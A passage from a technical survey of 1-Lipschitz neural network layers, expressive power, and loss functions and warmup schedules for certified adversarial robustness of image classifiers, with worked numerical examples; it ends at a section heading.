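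The frequency form uses the discrete Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies. If the convolution wraps around at the image borders, it acts on each frequency separately. For example, on a single channel whose pixels form a circle, a convolution that averages two neighbouring pixels has a Lipschitz constant of one. It leaves a constant image unchanged but reduces the finest pattern, alternating values of 1 and −1, to zero.

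A convolution with c channels has a c × c complex matrix at each frequency, and it is 1-Lipschitz exactly when every one of these matrices has a spectral norm of at most one. Any map that produces ordinary matrices within this bound, such as the Cayley transform, can therefore be applied at each frequency separately.

A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 frequencies, about half of them redundant because pixel values are real, so a Cayley layer inverts hundreds of matrices at each training step. Converting the result back to a kernel would produce a kernel as large as the image, with 114 times as many entries as a 3 × 3 kernel. The layer instead applies a Fourier transform to its input, multiplies each frequency by its matrix and transforms the result back. Storing the matrices after training avoids repeating the inversions, but every prediction still needs a forward and an inverse transform in each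 layer.

### Almost-orthogonal layers

Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) of 2022 avoids both inverses and iteration. It rescales each column of the matrix separately:

Φ(θ) = θ D^(−1/2), where D is diagonal with entries D_ii = Σ_j |(θᵀθ)_ij|.

The bound follows from comparing D with θᵀθ. In each row of D − θᵀθ, the diagonal entry equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. A symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues, so xᵀθᵀθx is at most xᵀDx for every x. Replacing x with D^(−1/2)x gives ‖Φ(θ)x‖² ≤ ‖x‖².

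If the columns of θ are perpendicular, AOL scales each to length one, so the resulting matrix is orthogonal. A diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 becomes the identity, whereas spectral normalisation would give entries of 1 and 0.33. The advantage is smaller when the columns are not perpendicular. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), AOL gives singular values of 1 and 0.41, and spectral normalisation gives 1 and 0.38. This difference can push training towards perpendicular columns. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that AOL layers, like the residual layers described next, end up nearly orthogonal after training.

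For convolutions, AOL computes D from the absolute values of the entries in the kernel θᵀ ⋆ θ, where ⋆ denotes convolution, so it works directly with kernels.

### Residual layers

A residual layer computes x + F(x), where F is a small subnetwork. Adding the input back makes very deep networks easier to train, but Luo and colleagues note that the general bound for such a layer is one plus the Lipschitz constant of F. Even if F is 1-Lipschitz, the product bound doubles with every layer.

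The convex potential layer (CPL) of Meunier and colleagues has a constant of at most one because its F is a gradient step. With a weight matrix W and the ReLU function σ, it computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

The term Wᵀσ(Wx + b) is the gradient of a convex function. If two points move continuously down this gradient, the distance between them never grows. Finite steps can overshoot, but the distance still cannot grow if the step size is at most 2/L, where L is the gradient's Lipschitz constant. Here L is at most ‖W‖², so any step size up to 2/‖W‖² is small enough.

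Where the neurons' on-off pattern is fixed, the layer's Jacobian is I − (2/‖W‖²)WᵀSW, where S is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of WᵀSW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. Since the Jacobian is symmetric, its spectral norm is at most one.

CPL uses the same step size for all neurons, so one large singular value of the weight matrix W can make the rest of the layer almost linear. If W is diagonal with entries 3 and 1 and the biases are zero, the first coordinate becomes x − 2 max(0, x), which equals −|x|. The second becomes x − (2/9) max(0, x), whose slope falls only from 1 to 0.78 when x becomes positive.

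The SLL layer, which Araujo and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives each neuron its own step size by using AOL's matrix D:

x − 2θD⁻¹σ(θᵀx + b).

With the same diagonal matrix as θ, both coordinates become −|x|. Hu and colleagues give a more general version, which multiplies each term in the sum for D_ii by q_j/q_i, where each neuron i has its own positive number q_i. The layer stays 1-Lipschitz for any choice of these numbers.

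### Costs compared

The formulas determine what each convolutional layer computes beyond an ordinary one:

| Layer | Extra work in each training step | Extra work at inference |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Power iteration | None |
| Cayley | Fourier transforms and a c × c inverse for each frequency | Fourier transforms |
| SOC | One convolution for each further term of the series | The same convolutions |
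| BRO | Fourier transforms and a small inverse for each frequency | Fourier transforms |
| AOL | Convolution of the kernel with itself | None |
| CPL | Power iteration and a second convolution | A second convolution |
| SLL | Convolution of the kernel with itself and a second convolution | A second convolution |

Prach and colleagues compared the memory use, speed and certified robust accuracy of 1-Lipschitz layers in 2024, before BRO and LipNeXt existed. Brau and colleagues cite that comparison as evidence that the residual term in CPL and SLL improves performance. But they decline to rank the layers, because the best choice depends on the available memory and computation, the architecture and the radius to certify.

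### ReLU, GroupSort and expressive power

Even with orthogonal weights, the activation function can keep a network's slope below the allowed maximum. The absolute value |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it is 1-Lipschitz. A ReLU network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), but the hidden weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1) each have length √2. Scaling both vectors to length one changes the output to |x|/2, which has only half the allowed slope.

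Anil and colleagues proved that no plain stack of layers can avoid this loss. Their result covers single-output networks whose weight matrices all have spectral norms of at most one and whose activation is 1-Lipschitz, never decreases and acts on each neuron separately. If the gradient of such a network has length one almost everywhere, the network is linear. No layer can lengthen the gradient during backpropagation, so no layer may shorten it if its length is to stay at one. ReLU blocks the gradient of every neuron that is off, so all neurons that affect the output must always be on, and ReLU then leaves their values unchanged.

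The same conflict appears in classifiers, although they don't need a slope of one everywhere. On MNIST, Anil and colleagues trained networks with orthonormal weights and a Lipschitz bound of 10. The steepest slope they observed was about 8 in the ReLU network and much closer to 10 in the network with their own activation. In the most tightly constrained ReLU networks, about 10% of the neurons were active for all the training data and so added no nonlinearity.

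The GroupSort activation divides a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the length of both the signal and the gradient. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin, and a network using it can compute |x| exactly. The first weights map x to (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and multiplying by the weights (1/√2, −1/√2) gives |x|.

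The advantage over ReLU grows with the number of dimensions. For two distributions in 512 dimensions with a true Wasserstein distance of 1, seven-layer networks gave estimates of 0.49 with ReLU and 0.88 with MaxMin. Sorting the whole layer gave 1.00, but networks that do this are often harder to train.

Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed and bounded set. Their proof requires a family of functions with two properties:

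- If the family contains f and g, it also contains their maximum and their minimum.
- For any two inputs and any two target values that differ by no more than the distance between the inputs, some function in the family takes these values.

Sorting gives the maximum and minimum, and a linear function can pass through any two permitted values. However, the absolute values in each row of the weight matrices after the first layer must sum to at most one, which is a different constraint. The proof places two networks side by side by stacking their first weight matrices, and stacking two matrices of spectral norm one can give a matrix of norm √2. In 2019 it was still unknown whether the result also holds under spectral-norm constraints, which most Euclidean certificates use.

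ReLU can achieve the same in a residual network. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied layers of the form x − τWᵀσ(Wx + b) with τ between 0 and 2/‖W‖², which include CPL. Apply such a layer to a pair of values (f, g) with W = (−1, 1)/√2, b = 0 and τ = 2. The result is

(f + max(0, g − f), g − max(0, g − f)),

which is the maximum followed by the minimum. A residual ReLU layer can therefore do the work of MaxMin. This does not contradict the theorem about ReLU, because that theorem excludes skip connections.

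The first approximation theorem of Murari and colleagues allows arbitrarily large width and depth and puts no norm constraint on the first linear map. It considers only those networks that happen to be 1-Lipschitz as a whole, so training would still need a penalty to enforce the bound. A second theorem removes that need by placing norm-constrained linear maps between the residual layers, and it also holds when the width is fixed.

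Classifiers have several logits, and the literature is inconsistent on this case. Murari and colleagues state that their density result extends to functions with several outputs, while Brau and colleagues, writing later, describe the general case as unknown. None of these theorems shows that gradient descent finds the approximating network.

### Optimising over orthogonal matrices

An optimiser that keeps the weights themselves orthogonal makes such maps unnecessary. If W is the current orthogonal matrix, G the gradient of the loss and η the step size, the update is

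W ← W exp(−η (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2).

The matrix in the exponent is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal, and multiplying W by it keeps W orthogonal. For example, if W is the identity, η = 0.1, and G has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), the update rotates W by 0.1 radians and leaves both singular values at 1. An ordinary gradient step would give singular values of about 1.006 and 0.806.

LipNeXt, a network that Hu and colleagues presented in January 2026, reduces the computation for this update enough to make it practical for models with one to two billion parameters. Large models train with small steps, so the exponent A is small and a few terms of the series are enough. LipNeXt uses terms up to A² if the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, up to A³ if it is below 0.25, and up to A⁴ if it is below 1. For larger norms, it computes the full exponential.

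The cut-off series gives a matrix that is only approximately orthogonal. For a 2 × 2 rotation at the first threshold, each step stretches lengths by about 2 parts in 10 million, which could add up to 0.2% over 10,000 steps. LipNeXt therefore replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch, by computing its singular value decomposition and setting all singular values to one.

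LipNeXt's second stabiliser adapts a common technique that averages the current weights with those from several steps earlier. Averaging two orthogonal matrices directly would break orthogonality. For example, the average of the identity and a 90-degree rotation shrinks every vector by 29%. LipNeXt instead adds up the exponents of the recent steps and applies half the sum, which in this example gives a 45-degree rotation.

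This approach works for ordinary matrices, but Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update for convolution kernels. LipNeXt uses no convolution kernels. At each image position, an orthogonal matrix R first mixes the channels. A fixed operation S then moves one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, wrapping values around at the image edges. Finally, Rᵀ reverses the mixing, so the layer computes RᵀS(Rx). S only rearranges numbers, so the whole operation preserves length. Without S, R and Rᵀ would cancel and no information would pass between positions. In one test on CIFAR-10, removing S lowered certified robust accuracy by almost 20 percentage points.

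Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around borders preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. This is true for kernels that are small compared with the image. A length-preserving kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself, but if a small kernel has several nonzero entries, some shift makes only its two outermost entries overlap, and their product is not zero. Without this restriction on size, the theorem is false. For example, on a circle of four pixels, the kernel (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 also preserves length.

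The rest of the block is another orthogonal matrix and an activation that takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels, 75% by default. With β = 0.5, this activation is equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation before and after it. The network also adds a learned number for each position, because wrap-around shifts treat all positions alike.

On a machine with eight H100 processors, a LipNeXt model with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes for one pass through ImageNet, while a block reflector network with 86 million parameters took 10.5 minutes. LipNeXt is faster partly because it trains with 16-bit numbers. The Fourier transforms in the block reflector network require complex arithmetic, for which the common training software has no equally compact format.

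The low precision is a drawback for certification because, as Brau and colleagues point out, the validity of the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Gram iteration on the stored matrices could bound their true norms, but rounding during the forward pass would still need a separate bound, as in Murray's certifier.

### Attention

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models and many recent image classifiers, do not fit this scheme because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors called tokens, for instance one per image patch. Attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all tokens. It computes the weights by applying softmax to dot products between tokens, so the input determines both the values to average and their weights.

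A small example shows why the slope has no limit. Take three tokens that are single numbers, t, r and −r, and set all weight matrices to one. Attention replaces the first token with

(t e^(t²) + r e^(tr) − r e^(−tr)) / (e^(t²) + e^(tr) + e^(−tr)).

At t = 0, the slope of this expression with respect to t is (1 + 2r²)/3, which keeps growing with r. It is 67 for r = 10 and 6,667 for r = 100.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs, and pixel values are bounded, but the known upper bounds on the constant are large. Luo and colleagues list one that contains the factor n(n + 1)(‖x‖ + δ)² for n tokens within distance δ of an input x. For 196 tokens, n(n + 1) alone is 38,612. A later bound is tighter by a factor of about √n but still grows with the number of tokens and the size of the inputs.

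Several substitutes avoid the unbounded dot product. One uses the negative squared distance between the two transformed tokens, which gives a finite constant, though the bound gets worse as the sequence grows. LipsFormer, a modified transformer, uses a scaled cosine similarity, which depends on the tokens' directions but not their lengths. It also replaces layer normalisation, because dividing a token by its standard deviation can amplify small changes without limit when that deviation is close to zero. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider these substitutes more useful for stable training than for certification.

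## Loss functions that enlarge the certified margin

Layers with a built-in bound limit how steep the logits can be, but whether training produces margins large enough for useful certificates depends on the loss function. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a certificate at a budget of 36/255 requires a margin of √2 × 36/255, or about 0.20.

### Rescaling and the accuracy-robustness trade-off

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number changes neither the predictions nor the adversarial examples. Dividing the logits of a classifier with Lipschitz constant L by L therefore gives a 1-Lipschitz classifier with the same predictions and certified radii, so fixing the constant at one does not restrict which predictions a classifier can make.

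*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument to reject the common view that 1-Lipschitz networks are inherently less accurate. To illustrate, Béthune and colleagues trained one to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with randomly assigned labels. They also proved a stronger statement for two classes, where the sign of a single score f(x) gives the prediction and |f(x)| is a certified radius. However complicated the boundary between the classes, some 1-Lipschitz function has the correct sign on both sides and a slope of one almost everywhere.

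These results concern which functions exist, whereas the loss determines which one training favours. For unconstrained networks, cross-entropy has no minimum on separable data, since larger logits keep lowering it. Béthune and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz constant must go to infinity as the loss goes to zero. In their MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. For 1-Lipschitz functions on a bounded set of inputs, they proved that a minimum does exist. Where it lies depends on the temperature t in the loss

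log(1 + exp(−y f(x)/t)),

where the label y is 1 or −1. (Béthune and colleagues multiply by a parameter τ instead of dividing by t, so their large τ is a low temperature.)

For example, suppose 90% of the data lie at x = 0 with label 1 and 10% at x = 1 with label −1. The function 0.5 − x is 1-Lipschitz and classifies everything correctly. But at temperature t = 1, the 1-Lipschitz function with the lowest average loss has f(0) = 2.34 and f(1) = 1.34, so it misclassifies the smaller group. At t = 0.25, the values are 0.82 and −0.18, so the function classifies both groups correctly but gives the larger group a smaller certified radius. The smaller group is misclassified when t exceeds 1/ln 17, or about 0.35.

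At very high temperatures, the loss is almost a straight line in y f(x), so minimising it maximises the average of y f(x), which is the average certified radius with errors counted as negative. This limit is a theorem. Béthune and colleagues proved that the resulting classifier can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50%, even when the classes do not overlap. They argue that at very low temperatures the minimiser approaches the highest possible accuracy on the training data, at the risk of overfitting.

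The behaviour of trained networks between these extremes is known from experiments. Béthune and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with 0.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using cross-entropy and two margin-based losses. Changing the parameters of each loss traced a curve on which robust accuracy fell as clean accuracy rose. With well-chosen parameters, clean accuracy reached 88.2%. These results support their claim that the loss, as well as the constraint, sets the trade-off. A different architecture might shift the curve, so the results do not show that it is the best attainable.

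### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues built the certificate into the loss. During training, their method adds

m = √2 L ε

to the logit of every wrong class before computing cross-entropy. The loss for an image x of class y becomes

log(1 + Σ exp(F_j(x) − F_y(x) + m)),

where the sum runs over all wrong classes j. With m = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. With the addition, the correct class still has the highest logit only if M exceeds m, which is exactly the condition for a certificate at ε. Subtracting m from the correct logit instead gives the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. In that form, m is called the offset.

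This loss depends on L through m, so training can reduce it by raising the margin or by lowering the bound on L. A penalty on the weights, by contrast, lowers L even when the margins are already large enough. Computing the bound during training takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. If ε is extremely large, a constant function minimises the loss. Tsuzuku and colleagues raise ε gradually, as the section on warmup schedules explains.

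Take an image with logits 0.5 for the correct class and 0.2 and −0.1 for two others, in a network with L = 1. The margin is 0.3 and the certified radius 0.21, so the prediction is certified at 36/255, or 0.14. Ordinary cross-entropy gives

log(1 + e^(−0.3) + e^(−0.6)) = 0.828.

An offset of 0.20 raises this to

log(1 + e^(−0.1) + e^(−0.4)) = 0.946.

Both values are close to log 3 (about 1.099), the ordinary cross-entropy when all three logits are equal. The prediction is already certified, but the loss is still high and training continues to enlarge this margin.

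Lipschitz-margin training can avoid this problem by changing the network's scale, which is impossible if L is fixed at one. Multiplying all the logits by 10 also multiplies L, M and m by 10, which leaves the certified radius unchanged but lowers the loss for this image to 0.327.

### The hinge loss

The multi-class hinge loss has the same target but stops there:

max(0, m − M).

The hinge loss is zero for every certified image, including the one in the example. For any other image, it falls by one for each unit increase in the margin, whether the image narrowly misses certification or is badly misclassified. Brau and colleagues describe the loss of Tsuzuku and colleagues as a smooth version of the hinge loss.

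The hinge loss stops increasing an image's margin once it reaches the target m, which leaves more of the network's limited slope for images that still lack a certificate. But because the loss gives no incentive to exceed m, a training image's margin may end up barely above m. The loss also compares the correct class with only the closest incorrect class, and its gradient changes abruptly when a different class becomes the closest.

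One of the losses that Béthune and colleagues tested, called HKR, keeps rewarding larger margins. For two classes it is

−y f(x) + α max(0, m − y f(x)).

The first term rewards a larger average margin without limit, and the second penalises margins below m. With α = 0, the loss depends only on the average margin, so the classifier may be inaccurate. A very large α makes the loss behave like the hinge loss.

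### Offset and temperature

Prach and Lampert's loss of 2022 gives networks with a fixed constant the freedom of scale that Lipschitz-margin training has. It divides the logits by a temperature t after subtracting the offset from the correct one, and multiplies the whole loss by t:

t log(1 + Σ exp((F_j(x) − F_y(x) + m)/t)).

The factor t in front keeps the gradient with respect to the logits from growing as t shrinks. For the image in the example, the loss is:

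| | t = 1 | t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No offset | 0.828 | 0.005 |
| Offset 0.20 | 0.946 | 0.033 |

The offset raises the loss by 14% at t = 1 but multiplies it by more than six at t = 0.1. The lower temperature makes the loss sensitive to differences of a few tenths, the typical size of margins in a 1-Lipschitz network. A low temperature matters more when there are many classes. If the correct logit leads each of 999 others by 0.3, softmax gives the correct class a probability of only 0.1% at t = 1, compared with 29% at t = 0.05. At t = 1, the gradient would be nearly the same for every image, whatever its margin.

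As the temperature t approaches zero, the loss approaches the hinge loss, which it exceeds by at most t log C for C classes. As t grows, all images affect the weights almost equally, and training maximises the average lead of the correct class, much as in the two-class case. The offset therefore sets the target margin, and the temperature sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between images above and below that margin.

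Brau and colleagues give √2 L ε as a typical offset. They report that higher temperatures improve certified robust accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy more. A larger offset also corresponds to a larger target radius, so in practice one has to tune both the temperature and the offset.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that dividing the logits by a temperature t during training is equivalent to multiplying the network's Lipschitz constant by 1/t. Training a 1-Lipschitz network with t = 0.1 and an offset of 0.20 is therefore the same problem, up to a constant factor, as training a 10-Lipschitz network with t = 1 and an offset of 2.0. Changing the temperature after training alters the stated probabilities but no certified radius, as the section on calibration discusses.

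### GloRo's extra class

Lipschitz-margin training adds the offset to all the wrong logits, including those of classes that are no threat to the prediction. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, leave the original logits alone and append one more, for a class written ⊥ that means "not certified". If k is the predicted class and K_i bounds the Lipschitz constant of logit i, the new logit is

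F_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ k of (F_i(x) + (K_i + K_k) ε).

This is the highest value any other logit could reach within ε, plus the most the predicted logit could fall. If F_k(x) is larger, no perturbation within ε can change the prediction. A tighter version replaces K_i + K_k with a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two logits, which is at most √2 L.

Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to the C + 1 logits, with ⊥ never the correct answer:

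log(1 + Σ exp(F_j(x) − F_y(x)) + exp(F_⊥(x) − F_y(x))).

In the example, the tighter version gives F_⊥ = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. This is below 0.5, so the prediction is certified, and the loss is 1.161. If the second logit were 0.4, F_⊥ would be 0.6 and the classifier would output ⊥.

The extra class concentrates training on the runner-up. With the original logits and L held fixed, the gradient that lowers the runner-up's logit is 3.0 times as large as the one that lowers the third logit, compared with 1.35 times in Lipschitz-margin training.

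If the correct class of a misclassified image is the runner-up, then F_⊥ = F_y + m, and the last term of the loss is exp(m) however high the correct logit is. Only a smaller m, and hence a smaller Lipschitz bound L, can reduce this term, although the other terms still push towards the correct class. Leino and colleagues obtained better certified robust accuracy with a loss that treats correctness and robustness separately. It is ordinary cross-entropy plus λ times a measure of how much the extra class changes the predicted probabilities.

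The extra class also gives a guarantee over the whole input space. If the network uses ε/2 in F_⊥, no two inputs within ε of each other can receive different class labels, though either may receive ⊥. The midpoint between two such inputs lies within ε/2 of both. If both receive class labels, each label must also be the midpoint's label, so the two labels are the same. The coding errors in GloRo described earlier do not affect this proof.

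A global bound has to cover the network's steepest point, though the network may be much flatter near most images. Even so, Leino and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of images that a classifier can certify with local bounds, another classifier makes the same predictions and certifies them all with a global bound. This second classifier's score grows in proportion to the distance from the decision boundary, so it is equally steep everywhere. They caution that training may not find such a network, and in their experiments it only partly succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was 15.8, the steepest slope they found was 11.0, and the steepest slope near a test image averaged 3.7. They estimate that using 11.0 in place of the upper bound would raise certified robust accuracy from 58% to 64%, although 11.0 is not a valid bound.

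### EMMA

A single extra logit can represent only one rival at a time. In a problem with many classes, several may be almost equally close to the correct one. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) therefore introduced EMMA ("efficient margin maximization"), a loss for GloRo networks that handles possible adversarial examples from any class at once. It drops the extra class and returns to offsets on the logits, but these now depend on the image and the class:

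log(1 + Σ exp(F_j(x) − F_y(x) + m_j(x))).

If every m_j(x) were √2 L ε, this would be Lipschitz-margin training again, so what is new is how the offsets vary. Brau and colleagues write that the offsets depend on the runner-up class, so that the loss requires a large radius against the closest rival class, whereas Lai, Huang and colleagues, whose own loss is described next, write that EMMA adjusts the logits of all the wrong classes dynamically. Together with a new residual architecture, EMMA gave the first deterministic robustness certificates on ImageNet.

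### Logit annealing

Certificate regularisation, which Singla and colleagues proposed in 2022, rewards the margin directly by subtracting γ max(0, M) from the cross-entropy, where γ is positive. The reward rises at the same rate for every correctly classified image, however large its margin already is, and is zero for misclassified ones. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) object that the term's gradient jumps at M = 0 and can dominate the gradient of the cross-entropy.

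They also argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant L lacks the capacity to give every image a large margin. The margin loss is 1 for a misclassified image and falls to 0 as the margin reaches a chosen value τ. Their theorem states that the average margin loss is at least the error rate minus two terms, one of which shrinks as the complexity of the functions the network can represent falls. A second inequality bounds this complexity by L/τ times the average length of the input vectors.

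The argument is plausible, but these inequalities are too loose to establish it for images. A CIFAR-10 image with all its values at 0.5 has length 27.7. With L = 1 and images of about this length, the combined bound is negative unless τ exceeds 55. A negative bound is uninformative because a margin loss is never negative. Margins in such networks are usually below 1.

The logit-annealing loss that Lai and colleagues propose takes the loss with offset and temperature and multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as an image becomes easier:

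−t (1 − p)^β log p.

Here p is the probability of the correct class after applying the offset and temperature, and β ≥ 0 sets how quickly the factor shrinks. Setting β = 0 gives Prach and Lampert's loss. The idea comes from the focal loss, which was designed to reduce the weight of easy examples in object detection.

The next table shows how fast each loss falls as the correct logit rises, for images with different margins. It assumes three classes, L = 1, an offset of 0.20 and a third logit that is 0.3 below the runner-up. The last column uses β = 1 for illustration.

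| Margin | Certified radius | Offset, t = 1 | Hinge | Offset, t = 0.1 | Logit annealing, t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | None | 0.74 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.00001 |

At t = 1, an image with four times the required margin still has two thirds of the influence of a misclassified one. Annealing halves the influence of images just above the target and slightly increases that of images below it.

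Lai and colleagues compared the certified radii that three losses produced on CIFAR-100. The median radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii varied most with certificate regularisation, which had a variance of 0.100, compared with 0.073 for cross-entropy and 0.080 for logit annealing. One would expect this if certificate regularisation mainly enlarges margins that are already large.

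The benefit at larger radii depends on the dataset. The table shows certified robust accuracy in percent for BRONet, a network of block reflector layers, with and without the new loss. BRONet-M and BRONet-L are its medium and large versions.

| Data and network | 36/255, without | 36/255, with | 108/255, without | 108/255, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet-M | 68.9 | 69.7 | 42.7 | 40.7 |
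| CIFAR-10, BRONet-L | 70.2 | 70.6 | 43.0 | 42.5 |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 36.4 | 37.6 | 17.5 | 19.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the loss produced more small certificates and fewer large ones, as expected when large-margin images get less weight. On ImageNet it improved both, and clean accuracy rose from 48.8% to 49.3%. Lai and colleagues report that the loss helps most on harder datasets. That fits their capacity argument, since fewer images in those datasets have margin to spare, but the ImageNet gain at 108/255 is larger than we would expect if the loss simply moved capacity from large margins to small ones.

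## Warmup schedules

The weight λ of a Lipschitz penalty and the radius ε that a loss demands do not have to stay fixed during training. Some researchers start with weaker settings and tighten them over the first epochs, which they call warmup. The same word covers four different changes:

- a penalty-free phase, in which the network first trains with λ = 0
- a penalty ramp, which raises λ gradually to its final value
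- a radius ramp, which raises ε gradually, together with any offset computed from it
- a learning-rate warmup, which starts with small optimiser steps and enlarges them

Learning-rate warmup leaves the training objective unchanged and only limits how far the weights move in each step. The other three change the objective. A penalty ramp shifts the balance between fitting the data and keeping the Lipschitz constant small. A radius ramp raises the margin required for each image, √2 Lε. With L = 1, this margin is 0.10 halfway to a target radius of 36/255 and 0.20 at the end. LiST, which the section on calibration describes, relaxes the Lipschitz constraint early in training.

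A delayed linear ramp combines a penalty-free phase with a penalty ramp:

λ(e) = λ_max · min(1, max(0, (e − s)/r)),

where e is the epoch, s the epoch at which the ramp starts and r its length. With s = 10, r = 20 and λ_max = 0.5, the weight is zero up to epoch 10, 0.25 at epoch 20 and 0.5 from epoch 30 onwards. Setting s = 0 removes the delay, while a very small r gives a penalty-free phase followed by a sudden jump. The same formula works for a radius ramp, with ε in place of λ. None of these schedules affects the validity of a certificate, which depends only on the final network.

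### Growth of the constant during ordinary training

Training without Lipschitz control greatly increases a network's Lipschitz constant. In 2023, Khromov and Singh tracked this growth in fully connected ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy on MNIST1D, a small set of one-dimensional signals modelled on handwritten digits. The table shows how much their lower bound (the largest Jacobian norm at any training input) and the product bound grew from initialisation to the end of training, averaged over four runs.

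| Width of hidden layers | Growth of lower bound | Growth of product bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63-fold | 66-fold |
| 65,536 | 40-fold | 10-fold |

Both bounds rose throughout training and levelled off late. They grew similarly with squared error, so cross-entropy's reward for ever larger logits is not the only cause. The trend also held on larger networks and datasets.

If the norm of the loss gradient never exceeds B, one step with learning rate η raises the spectral norm of a weight matrix by at most ηB, and T steps raise it by at most ηBT. Khromov and Singh derive an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant that grows in proportion to ηBT. This bound limits the growth but does not prove that growth must happen. Learning-rate warmup can slow the growth because raising the rate linearly from zero over five epochs halves the limit on the increase during those epochs.

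Later work looks at what drives the increase. Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), describes training with a stochastic differential equation that includes both the average gradient and the noise from computing gradients on small random batches. The thesis combines this equation with the first and second derivatives of the spectral norm to follow the product bound over time. In their review, Luo and colleagues summarise the result as three driving forces.

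Three effects change a layer's spectral norm during training. The average gradient raises the norm whenever stretching the layer's top singular direction further would lower the loss. The immediate effect of gradient noise is to raise the norm in some steps and lower it in others, which averages out to zero. But because the spectral norm is curved, noise also pushes it upwards on average. If a layer has weights (1, 0), its norm is 1, and noise that adds either 0.1 or −0.1 to the second weight raises the norm to about 1.005.

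Noise can therefore keep raising the bound after the average gradient has become small. Luo derives unbounded growth near convergence, whereas Khromov and Singh's curves level off, though growth from noise alone may be too slow to see in a single run.

A network's Lipschitz constant can grow during training without harm if the margins grow in proportion, but the measured growth may explain why the timing of a penalty matters. A penalty applied from the first step opposes the growth that normally accompanies learning, while one that starts late has to reverse a large increase.

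### How an early penalty can stall training

A small example shows that the same penalty can lead to a useful classifier or a useless one, depending on when it starts. Take three linear layers with a single weight each, all equal to w, so the score for an input x is w³x and L = w³. The data are x = 1 with label 1 and x = −1 with label −1. With the spectral-norm penalty, the objective is

log(1 + e^(−w³)) + (3/2)λw².

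Gradient descent increases a positive w exactly when

w / (1 + e^(w³)) > λ.

For λ = 0.2, this holds only when w lies between about 0.415 and 1.163. If training starts at w = 0.4, the weights shrink towards zero and every input gets the same score. If the network first trains with λ = 0 until w reaches 0.5, w then rises to 1.163 under the same penalty, and L is 1.57. The objective there is 0.594, compared with 0.693 at w = 0, so the penalty-free phase leads to a better solution of the same problem.

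The trap exists because the gradient of the classification loss with respect to one weight contains the product of the other two. As the weights shrink, this gradient vanishes faster than the penalty's gradient. A penalty ramp can also avoid the trap, since the lower limit is only about 0.20 at λ = 0.1, but w has to grow faster than the limit rises. Orthogonal layers avoid this trap without a schedule because their singular values cannot shrink.

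### Schedules in Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues start Lipschitz-margin training with a small radius ε and raise it linearly to its target over the first five epochs, a schedule they modelled on those used for learning rates. In their experiment on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, this increase took up about 3% of the 160 training epochs.

They also scale the offset for each image according to how well the network classifies it. If the full offset is m = √2 Lε and the image has margin M, the loss uses the offset

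min(m, max(0, M)).

With m = 0.20, a misclassified image with a margin of −0.3 gets no offset, an image with a margin of 0.1 gets an offset of 0.1, and an image with a margin of 0.3 gets the full 0.20. The offset of 0.1 leaves the correct class tied with the next-highest-scoring class.

This rule acts as an automatic warmup. An untrained network misclassifies about 90% of images in ten equally frequent classes, so the offsets have little effect at first and more as the network learns. Unlike the five-epoch ramp, the rule applies throughout training, and an image that the network never classifies correctly never gets an offset. Training treats the scaling factor as a constant when computing gradients, because the network could otherwise reduce the offset by lowering the margin.

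To justify both measures, Tsuzuku and colleagues remark that strong regularisation at the start can make training unstable, and that applying the offset only to correct predictions stabilises it. They report no run without the ramp or the scaling, so the effect of either on clean and robust accuracy is unknown.

### The penalty-free phase in LipLT training

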